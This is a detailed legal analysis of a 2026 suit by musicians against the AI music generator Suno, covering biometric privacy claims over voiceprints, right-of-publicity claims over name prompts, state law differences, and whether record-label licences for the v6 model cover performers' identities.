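In August 2026 the federal appeals court for Illinois upheld the dismissal of a suit by Samsung phone and tablet users because the users had not plausibly alleged that Samsung had their data, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Upholds Samsung Win In Biometric Privacy Suit*. Suno can't easily use this defence for its training data, because it collected and processed that data itself. But it could say that it deleted the tokens after training and kept only the weights.

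The musicians would answer that the weights contain the voiceprints. The Bayesian test could support them by showing that the finished model can pick out a singer. Suno would reply that no weight belongs to any one singer and that nobody could find an entry for Reilly in the model.

The law's deadline for destroying biometric data is hard to apply to a music model. A company must permanently destroy the data once it has served its purpose, or within three years of the person's last interaction with the company, whichever comes first. Most of the singers never interacted with Suno. If the weights were voiceprints, Suno might also have to retrain a model to remove one person, since developers have no reliable way to delete a single singer's influence. A judge might take these difficulties as a sign that the legislature did not have model weights in mind, or as a problem that Suno created.

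#### The conduct took place in Illinois

The *Avery* test, which requires the relevant events to have happened mainly in Illinois, is a serious obstacle for this count. The musicians' evidence connects the singers and Suno's sales to the state, but the alleged violation is the measuring, which the musicians say Suno directed from Massachusetts.

The closest comparison is a suit against Google by two Illinois residents, Steven Vance and Tim Janecyk. IBM had reportedly taken 100 million pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and Google allegedly acquired a dataset of faces from IBM to improve its facial recognition. In March 2024 Judge Beth Labson Freeman found that the allegations, even if true, would not show a violation in Illinois, according to MediaPost's *Judge Sides With Google In Battle Over Faceprint Database*. The plaintiffs amended their complaint, and that December a judge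 let a reduced version proceed (Konnath, 2024, *Google Must Face Trimmed BIPA Suit Over IBM Dataset*).

So scraping from outside Illinois does not necessarily defeat a BIPA claim at the start of a case, but it may later. Vance and Janecyk also sued Microsoft and Amazon over the same dataset and lost both cases in 2022, after the evidence showed that employees had handled it outside Illinois. A judge also dismissed voice claims against Amazon and the voice-security company Pindrop after finding that the events did not take place in Illinois, according to IAPP's *Amazon, Pindrop have BIPA suit dismissed*. The speakers in that suit had called an insurance company, a more direct connection than the one between Suno and the musicians.

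AI music companies have also argued that these cases don't belong in Illinois courts. In January Suno (2026) asked the judge in Woulard's case to dismiss it for lack of jurisdiction and improper venue, or to move it. Moreno's *Udio Urges Illinois Court To Ax AI Music Copyright Suit* (2026) reports that Udio similarly argued in April that running a website accessible nationwide doesn't give an Illinois court authority over how the company developed its technology.

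Isbell and the others avoided that dispute by suing in Suno's home state. But a Boston court's jurisdiction over Suno does not make an Illinois law apply more widely. Whether the law applies could depend on where Suno ran the computers, which it has not said publicly.

#### The singers did not consent

The musicians' position is strongest on BIPA's release requirement. The law requires a written release from the person or an authorised representative, and Suno has never claimed that it asked the singers whose recordings it scraped for one. The remaining question is whether some other agreement could count as a release.

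Suno could model its defence on Google's in a similar suit by musicians. Google (2026) opens its argument with the express licence that the plaintiffs gave YouTube, which Google owns. Suno has no such relationship with people who upload to YouTube, so it would have to explain how their permission to YouTube extends to Suno. Suno might also argue that a record label consented for its performers, but this would depend on the rights each contract gave the label.

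Meta won a voiceprint suit under California law because the judge found that the plaintiff had authorised the use of his voice data, according to Kimery's *Meta defeats California voiceprint suit as judge finds data use authorized* (2026). Suno could try the same defence against a musician who had accepted its terms as a customer. But accepting those terms would not amount to consent to earlier training, and the defence would not work against singers who had never used Suno.

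### The consent notice for customers' own voices

Suno asks customers for consent when they upload their own voices. Before saving a voice, they must accept that doing so involves "voice-related data that may be considered biometric information under certain laws" and consent to Suno collecting and processing that information under its terms of service and privacy policy. The musicians captured this notice on 21 April 2026 and attached it to their complaint.

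The plaintiffs use Suno's notice to argue that the company knew the law and ignored it when the voices belonged to professionals. The notice is good evidence that, by April, Suno recognised a legal risk in handling some voice data. But the phrase "may be considered" leaves open whether the data are biometric, and the notice doesn't mention voiceprints or training. A feature that reproduces one customer's voice has to isolate what is distinctive about it, perhaps with something like a speaker embedding, whereas training on millions of songs need not produce a separate profile of anyone.

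Unless the wording is older than the screenshot, the date also weakens the argument about what Suno knew when it trained v5.5 or earlier models, because the screenshot is from after v5.5's release. The screenshot would be more relevant to v6.

The notice may not be adequate even for the customers who see it. Users of Amazon's Alexa assistant sued over Voice ID, a feature that learns to recognise people by their speech. Amazon had told them that Alexa would learn their voices, but not that it was collecting a voiceprint, which is a biometric identifier. The judge found it plausible that this fell short of BIPA's requirements, but acknowledged that it was "a close call", according to Duane Morris' *Illinois Federal Court Allows Amazon “Alexa” Privacy Class Action To Proceed*. Suno's notice mentions biometric information but is vaguer than Amazon's about what is collected. It also doesn't state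 the purpose or storage period, which may appear in other documents or not at all.

### Damages and new model versions

BIPA lets a person recover $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or their actual losses if those are higher. It also provides for legal fees and injunctions. The musicians ask for the $5,000 rate or, alternatively, $1,000.

The musicians also allege that each later use of the voiceprints, "including in the training of each successive model version", was another violation. That would have been a strong claim in 2023, when the Illinois Supreme Court held in *Cothron v. White Castle* that a company violates BIPA every time it scans the same person. White Castle, a restaurant chain whose employees scanned their fingers to use its computers, had warned that it could owe more than $17 billion. The court said judges could award less than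 the full amount and invited the legislature to clarify the law.

The legislature amended BIPA in August 2024. A person can now recover only once for breaches of the consent rule if a company repeatedly collects the same identifier from them using the same method. A similar limit applies to repeated disclosures to the same recipient. In 2026 a federal appeals court applied the amendment to earlier conduct too, and experts expect the ruling to reduce settlements, according to Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026). Retroactivity matters little for the models the musicians tested, since even v4.5 came out nine months after the amendment.

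The musicians have two ways to seek more than one recovery. They could argue that a new codec is a different "method of collection", so v5 might count separately from v4.5. Suno would say that it always used the same method, downloading recordings and converting them into tokens. If Suno reused old tokens for a new model, it may not have collected anything the second time. The musicians could also rely on the ban on profiting, because the amendment limits only repeated collection and disclosure. Courts have not settled whether one person can collect separate sums under different parts of section 15.

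The size of the BIPA subclass is unknown. For illustration, we can assume that it has 10,000 singers and that the judge awards each the full statutory sum.

| Recoveries per singer | At $1,000 each | At $5,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| One in total | $10 million | $50 million |
| One each for v4.5, v5 and v5.5 | $30 million | $150 million |

The amendment makes the first row much more likely than the second. A separate recovery for profiting would add another $10 million or $50 million. After its June fundraising, Suno could probably survive any of these awards.

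Amazon's potential liability is much larger. Legal Newsline's *Amazon Alexa* reports that the Alexa class could include nearly 1.2 million people. If each recovered once, Amazon would owe about $1.2 billion to $6 billion. Bloomberg Law's *Alexa Users Win Class Status in Amazon Biometric Privacy Suit* (2025) reports that a judge certified the class in November 2025, defining it as the Illinois residents for whom Amazon had created a voiceprint. Amazon built Voice ID to recognise speakers, so its records should identify the class members. The musicians suing Suno would first have to show that the company created voiceprints.

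## Whether answering a name prompt uses a musician's identity

Sixteen of the musicians' seventeen counts rely on the right of publicity, which protects the traits people recognise someone by. A musician could therefore lose the BIPA claim because Suno's tokens aren't voiceprints, but still win a publicity claim by showing that Suno used the musician's name or sound to sell its product.

Under California's common law, a useful guide to these claims, the musicians must prove that Suno used their identities to its own advantage, without their consent, and injured them by doing so. Some states add requirements, usually about commercial purpose. Consent depends largely on what the musicians have signed with their labels, and the other elements depend on what Suno does with a name in a prompt.

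### Running the product and training the model

Isbell and the other plaintiffs argue that Suno is liable for responding to prompts that name musicians and for extracting the musicians' traits during training, and that either act alone would be enough.

The musicians say their name-prompt claim doesn't require a convincing imitation, as long as the song, description and picture together evoke the musician. They also argue that because the customer typed only a name, anything recognisable in the result must come from how Suno built its system. That is probably right, but a listener may recognise only the genre.

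The training claim is much broader. The musicians say that the model's whole ability to make music comes from the traits Suno extracted, so Suno uses their identities every time the model runs. Taken literally, Suno uses the identities of Isbell and millions of other musicians even when a customer asks for a birthday song and names nobody. But nobody could recognise Isbell in that song, and an identity is by definition something people can recognise.

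Illinois law also requires a "public use or holding out" of the identity. The musicians argue that Suno holds them out by boasting that it trained on practically all the music on the open internet, but such a broad claim does little to identify any particular musician.

Judge Kelley could therefore accept the name-prompt claim and reject the training claim. The musicians could still use evidence about training to show that Suno's responses to names are not accidental. But they would lose their best argument for an order that affects the model itself rather than the text box where users enter prompts.

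### Identity without a name or a face

The musicians rely on four federal appeals decisions in which a company evoked a celebrity without using the person's full name, picture or actual voice.

In *Carson v. Here's Johnny Portable Toilets* (1983), a Michigan company had named its toilets "Here's Johnny", the phrase that introduced Johnny Carson on *The Tonight Show*, and added the slogan "The World's Foremost Commodian". The founder admitted choosing the phrase because people associated it with Carson, and the court held that the company had appropriated his identity. The court added that a "John William Carson" toilet would have used his real name without appropriating his identity, because the public would not have thought of the celebrity. That remark works against the musicians because it means that using someone's name does not always appropriate their identity.

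The plaintiffs also typed "MC Hammer", and Suno returned a song called "Hammer Time", a catchphrase that the insurer GEICO had used as the title of a commercial starring the rapper.

In *Midler v. Ford* (1988), Ford's advertising agency wanted Bette Midler to sing "Do You Want to Dance" in a car commercial. When her manager refused, the agency hired one of her former backing singers and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as possible. The agency had a licence for the song and never used Midler's name or picture. The court held that a company breaks California law if it deliberately imitates a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. It did not go so far as to hold that every vocal imitation in an advertisement is unlawful.

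Tom Waits won a similar case, *Waits v. Frito-Lay*, in 1992. He refused on principle to make commercials, so an agency promoting Doritos hired a singer who could copy his growl. A jury awarded him $375,000 in compensation and $2 million in punitive damages for the imitation, and the appeals court upheld both awards. The trial judge had told the jury to consider only Waits's voice, and Waits's own lawyer agreed that the law did not protect his style.

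The broadest of the four is *White v. Samsung* (1992). Samsung's advertisement showed a robot in a wig, gown and jewellery beside a game board like the one on *Wheel of Fortune*, where Vanna White turned the letters. The court found that the robot was not her "likeness" under California's statute, but it let her common-law claim go to a jury because the details together pointed so clearly to her. Isbell and the other plaintiffs overstate the ruling when they write that the court "held that her identity was exploited". The judges decided only that a jury could find this. When the full court refused to rehear the case, Judge Alex Kozinski objected that the decision gave celebrities control over anything that reminds the public of them.

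In all four cases, the audience could identify one particular person from the company's material. A style doesn't identify one person, because many musicians share it. A reasonable test for Suno's songs is whether a listener who hasn't seen the prompt would think of the musician or only of a kind of musician.

In these cases, each company also used a celebrity to sell something unrelated, such as a car or a toilet, whereas Suno sells the music itself. The musicians can argue that this makes Suno's conduct worse, because the imitation is the product. Suno can argue that its conduct is more defensible, because making music in someone else's style is ordinary musical practice and using a star's voice to advertise crisps is not.

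### Blues for Buddy Guy and a saxophone for Ed Calle

When the plaintiffs typed "buddy guy" into v5.5, they got a slow Chicago blues song with overdriven guitar, at about 74 beats a minute, and a picture of a suitcase by a kitchen door. In their New Jersey count, they argue that the song, picture and description together take Guy's attributes, much as the wig and the game board took White's.

The comparison with *White* is imperfect because Samsung's audience had to work out from the robot who was meant. Suno's customer has already typed "buddy guy", so the song and picture don't have to identify anybody. If someone who hadn't seen the prompt would hear only a competent blues song, the musicians have no claim based on the sound and must rely on Suno's use of the name.

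A close vocal imitation would be much stronger evidence. The plaintiffs typed Waits's name with a space between each letter and say that v5.5 returned a song in his gravelly half-growl. If listeners agreed, the result would closely resemble his case against Frito-Lay, with two differences. The song was not an advertisement, although a customer could use it as one, and Suno could deny that the imitation was deliberate, since its filter replaces "tom waits" when a customer types the name normally. The plaintiffs call the filter a pretext. Its failure to catch the spaced-out name suggests carelessness, but they would need more evidence to show that Suno wanted customers to get around it.

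Ed Calle is a saxophonist with no singing voice for Suno to copy, so he has to show that the sound of his saxophone identifies him. *Motschenbacher v. R.J. Reynolds* (1974) is a useful precedent. In that case, a cigarette commercial showed a racing driver's car but not his face, and the court let him sue because the car's distinctive decorations made some viewers think he was the driver. By the same reasoning, a tone or a way of attacking a note could identify a player. But the commercial used film of the driver's actual car, and Calle would have to find listeners who heard Suno's saxophone and thought of him. The statute in Florida, his home state, makes this harder because it doesn't list voice, let alone the sound of an instrument. His best evidence may be that Suno titled the songs "Ed Calle."

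Composers' claims are even further from *Midler*. The plaintiffs typed "Maria Schneider Orchestra" and got lush big-band jazz, which they say evokes Schneider's work. Composers differ from one another mostly in harmony, orchestration and form, which are hard to separate from musical style.

For a little-known session player, the musicians rely on their argument that Suno would not have made a name work in prompts if it were useless. That argument assumes what they have to prove, because a text box accepts almost any name.

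An obscure player would probably fail the *Midler* test, which protects only widely known voices. Illinois doesn't require fame, but its law defines identity as an attribute that identifies the individual to an ordinary, reasonable viewer or listener. In *Dancel v. Groupon* (2019), the federal appeals court for Illinois applied that definition to Instagram usernames that Groupon had displayed beside restaurant deals. It held that a court would have to consider whether each username identified a particular person. A session player's full name would usually identify a person better than a username would, though a common name might not.

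### Who uses the name

Klein reports that Suno's lawyers compare a prompt to a producer in a studio saying "let's go for something here with more of a Jason Isbell vibe". They say there is "nothing unlawful" about using a musician's name to describe a sound. A spokesperson had earlier said the platform exists to help people make original music, "not to trade on anyone's name" (Houghton, 2026, *Suno steals Artist Identities, Jason Isbell wants to stop it*).

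On this account, the customer uses the name and Suno carries out the request. *Midler* offers some support, because Bette Midler sued Ford and its agency rather than the backing singer who followed instructions to imitate her. If a customer typed "the chicks" and put the result in a commercial, that customer would be the obvious defendant.

The musicians reply that their claims concern what Suno did before any user typed a prompt. Suno designed and trained the system, decided which names to block and charged for access. Unlike a backing singer, who does one job for one client, Suno offers the same service to millions of people and profits from all of them.

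Two cases against Facebook show how a court might divide responsibility. In *Cross v. Facebook* (2017), a country rapper sued over pages where users criticised him and Facebook sold advertising. A California appeals court held that Facebook had not used his identity, because other people had made the pages and the advertisements did not feature him. In *Fraley v. Facebook* (2011), a federal judge let users sue because Facebook had turned their clicks on "Like" buttons into advertisements with their names and pictures.

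Suno falls somewhere between the two. The customer supplies the name, but Suno's software writes the song, so Suno can't present itself as a mere host. The musicians' argument is strongest when the software repeats the name, because the name is then part of what Suno delivers. Suno's v5 titled songs "Guy Forsyth" and "Jon Langford", and v6 put Willie Colón's name into the lyrics of a salsa song, according to Houghton.

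Suno could still object that delivering the song to a single customer is hardly a public use. The musicians can point out that Suno gives songs web addresses and sharing buttons, and that the service is open to the public. Nobody has reported whether or how Suno addressed this point in its motion.

### A search index and a generator

If accepting a name were enough to use a musician's identity, every music shop and streaming service would need permission to let customers search by artist. The musicians say they do not object to search. They argue that a streaming service uses "Jason Isbell" to find his records, whereas in Suno the name "points inward", to a capability of the model itself.

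Isbell may earn a royalty when somebody searches for him on a streaming service and plays one of his songs, but he earns nothing when somebody types his name into Suno and gets a new song, which might take the place of one of his own. But competition alone doesn't violate the right of publicity. Another Americana singer can win over Isbell's fans without owing him anything, so the musicians have to object to the use of his identity in producing the substitute.

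The use of names in *Habush v. Cannon* (2013) falls between these examples. A Wisconsin law firm paid search engines to show its advertisement to people who searched for two rival lawyers by name. The rivals sued under the state's privacy statute. An appeals court ruled against them because the firm had not used their names visibly. The court compared the tactic to opening an office next to a competitor's.

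*Habush* would help Suno if its filter worked as the company says, replacing a musician's name with genre tags so that the model never receives the name. Suno would then be directing the customer to a genre, much as a shop assistant might. The case would help less if the model received the name and generated that musician's sound. *Habush* also applied Wisconsin law, which the musicians do not invoke, and the rival firm in that case offered its own legal services rather than an imitation of anyone.

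The distinction between a locator and a generator therefore depends on an unresolved question of fact, namely what reaches Suno's model.

### Commercial purpose

The Illinois statute counts a use of identity as commercial if it is connected with selling a product, advertising one or raising funds. The musicians can easily point to commercial activity because Suno sells subscriptions. They say every song Suno generates for a subscriber is part of a sale.

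*Lukis v. Whitepages* (2020) supports the musicians' view that free songs are commercial too. A federal judge in Chicago let a woman sue a directory company that had used people's names in free previews of background reports to sell subscriptions. Suno can distinguish the case because Whitepages showed visitors her name as a sample of what it sold, while Suno's customers supply the names.

The musicians call this "pull" rather than "push" advertising. Traditional advertisers put a celebrity in front of the public, while Suno waits for customers to ask for one. That description fits the service, but it may not satisfy a law written for advertisements. Illinois also exempts many musical works that portray or impersonate someone, unless the work is itself a commercial advertisement. To avoid that exemption, the musicians have to focus their argument on Suno's service rather than on any individual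 song.

#### The affiliates' tutorials

Some people who promote Suno for money come closer to ordinary advertising. Jamie Aplin, a YouTube creator, made the February 2026 video in which Suno rejects "foo fighters". He says in the video that Suno offered him the affiliate link he uses, which pays a commission when viewers subscribe. He also teaches viewers how to "get around" the ban on artists' names and still make a track that sounds similar to the artist. He sells a catalogue of prompts for imitating a particular act.

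Another affiliate, Tim Makes Media, posted a video in November 2025 with a clip that the plaintiffs say sounds identifiably like Justin Bieber. The prompt asked for "Justin Bieber's tone and phrasing". The creator said he had perhaps "made it through the firewall", and the plaintiffs take "firewall" to mean the name filter.

These videos are good evidence that some customers want imitations and that people with a financial link to Suno advertise them. It is less clear that Suno is responsible for what the creators said. The musicians argue that Suno can control its promoters. They cite the terms of its Spark Program, under which Suno pays people to post about it, approves their posts in advance and can demand changes. But they don't claim that either creator belonged to Spark, and the terms they cite took effect on 30 July 2026, after both videos appeared.

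Aplin's lesson is also about imitating artists without typing their names. It supports the accusation that Suno can copy particular musicians, but it doesn't show that Suno uses their names to do so. The musicians don't say that either affiliate advertised an imitation of any of them.

#### The Mary J. Blige advertisement

According to Klein, Suno withdrew an advertisement involving the singer Mary J. Blige after learning that she had not authorised it. Stereogum's *Jason Isbell, David Lowery, & More Sue Suno For Violating Rights Of Publicity* (2026) began with a joke that everyone hated Suno except Blige, so at least one music journalist seems to have thought she supported the company.

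An unauthorised celebrity advertisement is the classic case for the right of publicity, and Blige, who is not one of the 20 plaintiffs, would probably have a simpler claim than any of them. The episode is modest evidence that Suno accepts that it needs permission to use a star in its own marketing. It doesn't follow that Suno needs permission to answer a prompt, and the company could withdraw the advertisement without conceding anything about prompts.

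### What the musicians say they lost

The musicians allege that Suno has injured them by reducing the commercial value of their identities, diverting licensing and endorsement income, making their sound less distinctive by flooding the market, and taking away their control over what the public associates with them. They name no lost licence or endorsement in the first complaint.

That gap may not defeat the claim. The jury in *Waits* awarded $100,000 for the market value of his services, $75,000 for harm to his goodwill and future publicity value, and $200,000 for injury to his peace, happiness and feelings. More than half of the compensation was for something other than money he could have earned. But Waits objected to commercials on principle, and listeners mistook the singer in a radio campaign for him. Isbell has a handful of test songs that his own side generated, and he would have to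 show that other customers made similar ones or that the mere availability of the service harmed him.

A market price for this kind of permission may be emerging. The plaintiffs point to Udio, which plans a licensed service that would let customers make songs with the voices of artists who opt in and would pay those artists. Such deals could help a court estimate what Suno should have paid a star, but they are much less useful for a session player whom nobody has asked to license a voice or a saxophone tone.

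In Illinois, a successful plaintiff can recover actual damages and the defendant's profits, or $1,000 if that is greater. Ike Reilly could therefore recover money without showing that he lost any work because of Suno.

### How the state laws differ

The table covers six of the most important laws in the case as they apply to living musicians.

| Law | What it protects | What kind of use it covers |
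|---|---|---|
| Illinois Right of Publicity Act | Any attribute that identifies the person to an ordinary viewer or listener | Public use to sell, advertise or raise funds |
| New York Civil Rights Law, section 51 | Name, portrait, picture, likeness or voice | Use within the state for advertising or trade |
| California common law | Identity in a broad sense, including a distinctive voice that someone imitates | Use to the defendant's advantage that causes injury |
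| Tennessee statute, with the ELVIS Act | Name, photograph, likeness and voice, including a simulated voice | Commercial use, unauthorised release of a voice, and some tools for producing one |
| Florida statute | Name, portrait, photograph or other likeness | Public use that directly promotes a product or service |
| Massachusetts statute | Name, portrait or picture | Use within the state for advertising or trade |

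California's common law suits the musicians better than its statute. In *Midler*, the statute didn't apply because the voice in the commercial belonged to a backing singer imitating Midler, and only the common law covered the imitation. Suno would likewise argue that the statute doesn't cover any voice its model synthesises, because that voice isn't the musician's own.

Florida could be the most difficult of the six states for the name-prompt claim. The state's supreme court held in *Tyne v. Time Warner* (2005), a case about the film *The Perfect Storm*, that the statute covers only uses that directly promote a product or service. The Massachusetts statute doesn't mention voice, so Ezra Furman, the plaintiff who probably lives there, would have to rely mainly on her name.

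New York allows only one year to sue. The musicians sued on 31 August 2026, about three weeks less than a year after v5's release but well over a year after v4.5's. Suno could argue that any New York claim about v4.5 is too late, and perhaps also any claim about training it had finished before September 2025. The musicians would answer that each new response to a prompt is a new use.

Illinois updated its act for AI, effective January 2025, and it now covers digital replicas. The definition of a replica depends partly on whether a reasonable person would believe that the voice or likeness is a particular individual's. The musicians did not rely on this provision in their first complaint, perhaps because it would require a much closer imitation than their broader theory does.

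#### Tennessee's ELVIS Act

Tennessee passed the Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act, or ELVIS Act, in March 2024 in response to AI voice cloning. The act took effect that July and added voice to a 1984 statute that had protected a person's name, photograph and likeness. The law's definition of voice includes a simulation if people can readily identify the sound and attribute it to a particular individual.

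Isbell lives in Tennessee, and Suno can't defeat his claim under the statute merely because a model generated the vocals on "Paper Bell". But he would still have to show that listeners can identify the voice as his, and a generic country twang wouldn't be enough.

The act also makes companies liable for tools whose primary purpose or function is to produce a person's photograph, voice or likeness without authorisation. A service that clones celebrities and does little else would fit that description. Suno makes songs of every kind, and its customers can use it without naming anyone, so the musicians would struggle to show that imitation is its primary purpose.

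The plaintiffs seem to recognise the difficulty. In their Tennessee count, they use the statute's old name and describe only its general rule against commercial use. They mention the tool provision elsewhere in the complaint and acknowledge that it would require them to prove both primary purpose and knowledge.

### The voice actors who sued Lovo

The closest comparison so far is a New York case about cloned speaking voices. Two voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, sued Lovo, a company that sells computer-generated narration. In July 2025, the court allowed their publicity claims to proceed (*Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc.*, Oetken, 2025).

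Anonymous clients had hired both actors through Fiverr, a marketplace for freelance work. Lehrman's client promised to use his recordings for "research purposes only" and paid him $1,200. Sage's client told her that she was reading test scripts for radio advertisements and that nobody outside the company would hear the recordings. She received $400 according to the court, or $800 according to the BBC. Lovo's lawyers later identified Lehrman's client as a Lovo employee, and the actors say Sage's client was one of the company's founders.

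BBC's *Federal judge says voice-over artists' AI lawsuit can move forward* reports that the couple were driving near their home in New York City, listening to a podcast about AI and the Hollywood strikes, when a chatbot on the programme spoke in what sounded like Lehrman's voice. They then discovered that Lovo was selling his voice as "Kyle Snow" and Sage's as "Sally Coleman". The actors allege that Kyle Snow was the software's default voice and that customers may have used it in thousands of projects. They also say that Lovo played Sage's real and cloned voices side by side in a 2020 pitch to investors.

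Judge J. Paul Oetken dismissed most of the federal trademark and copyright claims but found that New York's publicity law can cover misappropriation of a voice. The actors' breach-of-contract and state consumer protection claims also survived. Tushnet (2025), in *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP*, did not agree with every detail but considered the opinion a useful guide.

Lovo's main argument on publicity was that New York's recent law on digital replicas of dead people implied that the older statute did not protect the living against them. Oetken rejected this argument, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (2025). The ruling would make it hard for Suno to argue that a synthetic voice falls outside the New York statute simply because a computer made it.

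The actors had much better evidence of imitation than Isbell does. Friends and colleagues told them that the podcast voice was virtually identical to Lehrman's, and people who work with voices stated that it was a replica. Lovo acknowledged making the two voices from the actors' recordings and advertised its cloning as near perfect. Suno advertises original music and denies that its software imitates anyone.

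Lovo copied the actors' voices and hid their names behind pseudonyms, while Suno responds to musicians' names but has not been shown to have copied their voices. In the New York count of the first complaint, the musicians therefore allege that Suno used their "names and likenesses" and leave out voice. That avoids the hardest factual question, whether Suno copied their voices, but it also makes Oetken's ruling less directly useful to them.

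A weak resemblance can defeat such a claim in New York. Lindsay Lohan sued the maker of a video game over a character that she said was based on her. In 2018 the state's highest court accepted that a computer-generated figure could count as a person's portrait, but ruled against her because the character was not recognisable as her, according to Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (2025). Suno can make the same argument about a generic song and picture, but not about a song whose title is a plaintiff's name.

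Isbell and the other musicians cite Oetken mainly on commercial purpose. They say he found that using the actors' identities in online tutorials and investor presentations could count as both advertising and trade. But the actors could identify the event where Lovo presented Sage's voice. The musicians allege only "on information and belief" that Suno used their identities to raise money, reasoning that technology companies routinely demonstrate their products to investors. They would need discovery to find out whether anyone at Suno typed a plaintiff's name while demonstrating the product to an investor.

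## Whether a record label's licence covers the performer's identity

Suno launched v6 nine days after the musicians sued, and says it trained the model on music licensed from record companies. According to Houghton, the musicians reply in their amended complaint that a label's licence for a recording does not include the performer's identity. They are probably right for most performers, because a label can't license something it never owned. But v6 also causes them a problem if it responds to the name of a musician whose recordings Suno never used to train it, because that would show that a model doesn't need a musician's recordings to respond to their name.

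### Recording, composition and identity

A company that wants to use a famous song may need permission for the recording, the composition and the performer's name and voice. A record label usually controls the recording, and the songwriter or a music publisher controls the composition, meaning the melody and lyrics. Performers keep the rights to their names and voices unless they have licensed them.

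The rights to a recording, the song and the performer's identity often belong to different people. Warner's label Atlantic controls Sam & Dave's 1967 recording of "Soul Man", Isaac Hayes and David Porter wrote the song, and Sam Moore's widow is now suing over his identity. Phil Elverum, by contrast, writes his own songs and runs his own label, so he probably holds all three rights.

*Midler* shows why copyright licences and the performer's permission need separate treatment. Ford's agency had licensed the composition and paid for its own recording, so it lacked only Midler's permission.

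### What musicians sign away

A typical recording contract gives the label ownership of the recordings or an exclusive licence to them. It also lets the label use the artist's name, approved photographs and biography, and pass that permission on to others, but usually only to market the recordings made under the contract. This permission allows Spotify to show a singer's name beside a track. The artist normally keeps the rights to merchandise and endorsements, although some labels have negotiated "360" deals that give them a share of the income from these.

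Suno could argue that training is a new way to exploit a recording, and that the name clause therefore covers it too. Courts sometimes read old contracts to cover new technology. In 1998 a federal appeals court held that Disney's 1939 licence to use Stravinsky's *The Rite of Spring* in *Fantasia* was broad enough to cover home video. But the videotape contained the same film, whereas a new song in the style of Sam Moore is not one of his records in another format.

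The contracts vary, though, and an unusually broad one might let a label license a singer's voice for anything. Since January 2025, laws in California and New York have voided vague clauses that let a digital replica do work the performer would have done in person, but only if the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union agreement. Many signed musicians had a lawyer, so these laws would not protect them.

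Tennessee's ELVIS Act lets a label sue on behalf of an artist it has under exclusive contract. That power to enforce the artist's rights doesn't include a power to license them, though Suno might cite it as a sign that labels can act for their artists.

### What Suno licensed for v6

Suno released v6 on 9 September 2026, offering the main model and the more experimental v6-wild to subscribers and v6-mini to everyone. Its chief product officer, Jack Brody, said the company trained v6 "entirely from scratch" on different data from its predecessors, with nothing from Universal or Sony, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music, BMG* (2026). He described the data as a mixture of licensed material and user data. Suno said the user data consisted of preferences, such as which of two songs a customer liked better, not uploaded audio.

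Brody told Axios that the licensed music in the training data was Warner's. Music from BMG and participating Believe artists was only "now being added". v6 therefore seems to have depended mainly on Warner's catalogue at launch.

The three companies announced rather different terms.

| Partner | Music | Names and voices | Suno's earlier use of the music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warner | Licensed, with an opt-in for compositions in new AI songs | Opt-in | Settled with Warner's copyright suit |
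| BMG | Recordings and compositions, with participation by choice | No terms announced | Settled for recordings and compositions |
| Believe and TuneCore | Music of participating artists and labels | Separate opt-in to new products, no terms on voices announced | No terms announced |

Warner's November 2025 agreement is the most useful to the musicians. The companies promised artists and songwriters "full control over whether and how" Suno uses their names, images, likenesses, voices and compositions in new AI-generated music, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music Group strikes ‘landmark’ deal with Suno*. The list omits recordings, presumably because Warner controls them and can license them without asking the singer. So Suno has publicly treated the use of a singer's voice as requiring the singer's permission, even when the label has already agreed to a deal.

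It is less clear how far the promise extends. Suno's *A new chapter in music creation* tied the opt-in to new "creation experiences" from participating artists, which suggests a separate product and not a rule for every song v6 makes. In September, *Introducing v6* (Shulman, 2026) still listed that product under future plans. Suno can therefore say that it asks permission to sell an experience built around an artist, and that its ordinary text box is not such an experience. A voluntary promise to Warner also doesn't establish what the law requires.

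BMG's terms are vaguer. According to Bertelsmann's *BMG and Suno Forge AI Music Alliance* (2026), the deal covers BMG's recorded and publishing catalogue, and artists and songwriters "who choose to participate" have their rights protected and are paid. MusicRadar's *AI's ties to major labels deepen as Suno strikes licensing deal* takes this to mean that BMG licenses only the participants' music. If so, BMG's artists can choose whether Suno trains on their music, an option Warner did not announce for its own artists. But someone who agrees to let Suno train on a recording has not obviously agreed to let customers request their voice by name.

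Believe (2026) separates the two decisions more clearly. Music from participating artists and labels goes into the models, and those artists and labels can then choose whether to join the new products. The phrase "artists and labels" could allow a small label to consent on a performer's behalf, at least for the recordings.

### Udio's opt-in

Isbell and the other plaintiffs point to Udio as the competitor that tried to license publicity rights, although all three major record companies sued it in 2024 for training on their recordings. Udio later settled with Universal and Warner. Bloomberg Government's *Warner Music Ends IP Suit With AI Song Generator Udio* (2025) reports that the Warner deal covers recordings and publishing and provides for models trained on "licensed and authorized music".

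Udio's planned service will offer remixes and covers as well as new songs. Its selling point is imitation, so Udio has to ask performers for permission to use their voices. Suno wants to sell general-purpose music first and artist-based products later, which helps Suno explain why it has not asked every performer. That explanation fails if its general-purpose product already imitates people who never opted in.

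### Typing musicians' names into v6

According to 송, the plaintiffs retyped every musician's name from the first complaint into v6, and v6 accepted them all. They also tried new names. "Franz Nicolay" on its own produced an accordion-led song that Suno described as theatrical folk punk with a touch of cabaret. "Willie Colon", typed without an accent, repeatedly produced salsa built around the trombone, Colón's instrument. Some titles referred to him, and some lyrics included his name, spelled with the accent.

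Suno's spokesperson replied that the current models convert artists' names into general descriptions of musical characteristics and don't allow direct imitation, Houghton reported. The Nicolay song fits that account well, because "accordion, folk punk, cabaret" is a general description that software could have derived from reviews without processing any of his records.

The Colón lyrics don't fit as well because, as with the earlier songs titled "Guy Forsyth" and "Ed Calle", the name must have reached the part of the product that writes the words. The accent suggests that the software did more than copy the prompt, although Colón is a common surname and a language model might add the accent without linking the name to him. Suno's account of the music could still be true if the music model receives only the description. That would help Suno against a claim about Colón's sound, but not one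 about his name.

The results for The Chicks are awkward for both sides. The band made its best-known records for Sony labels, and Brody said v6 contains no Sony data. Yet Emily Strayer's name still produced a banjo and Martie Maguire's a fiddle. Isbell and colleagues attribute such details to how Suno built its system. On v6, the details may come from text about the band. Using that text is also a design decision, but a much less damaging one than copying Maguire's playing.

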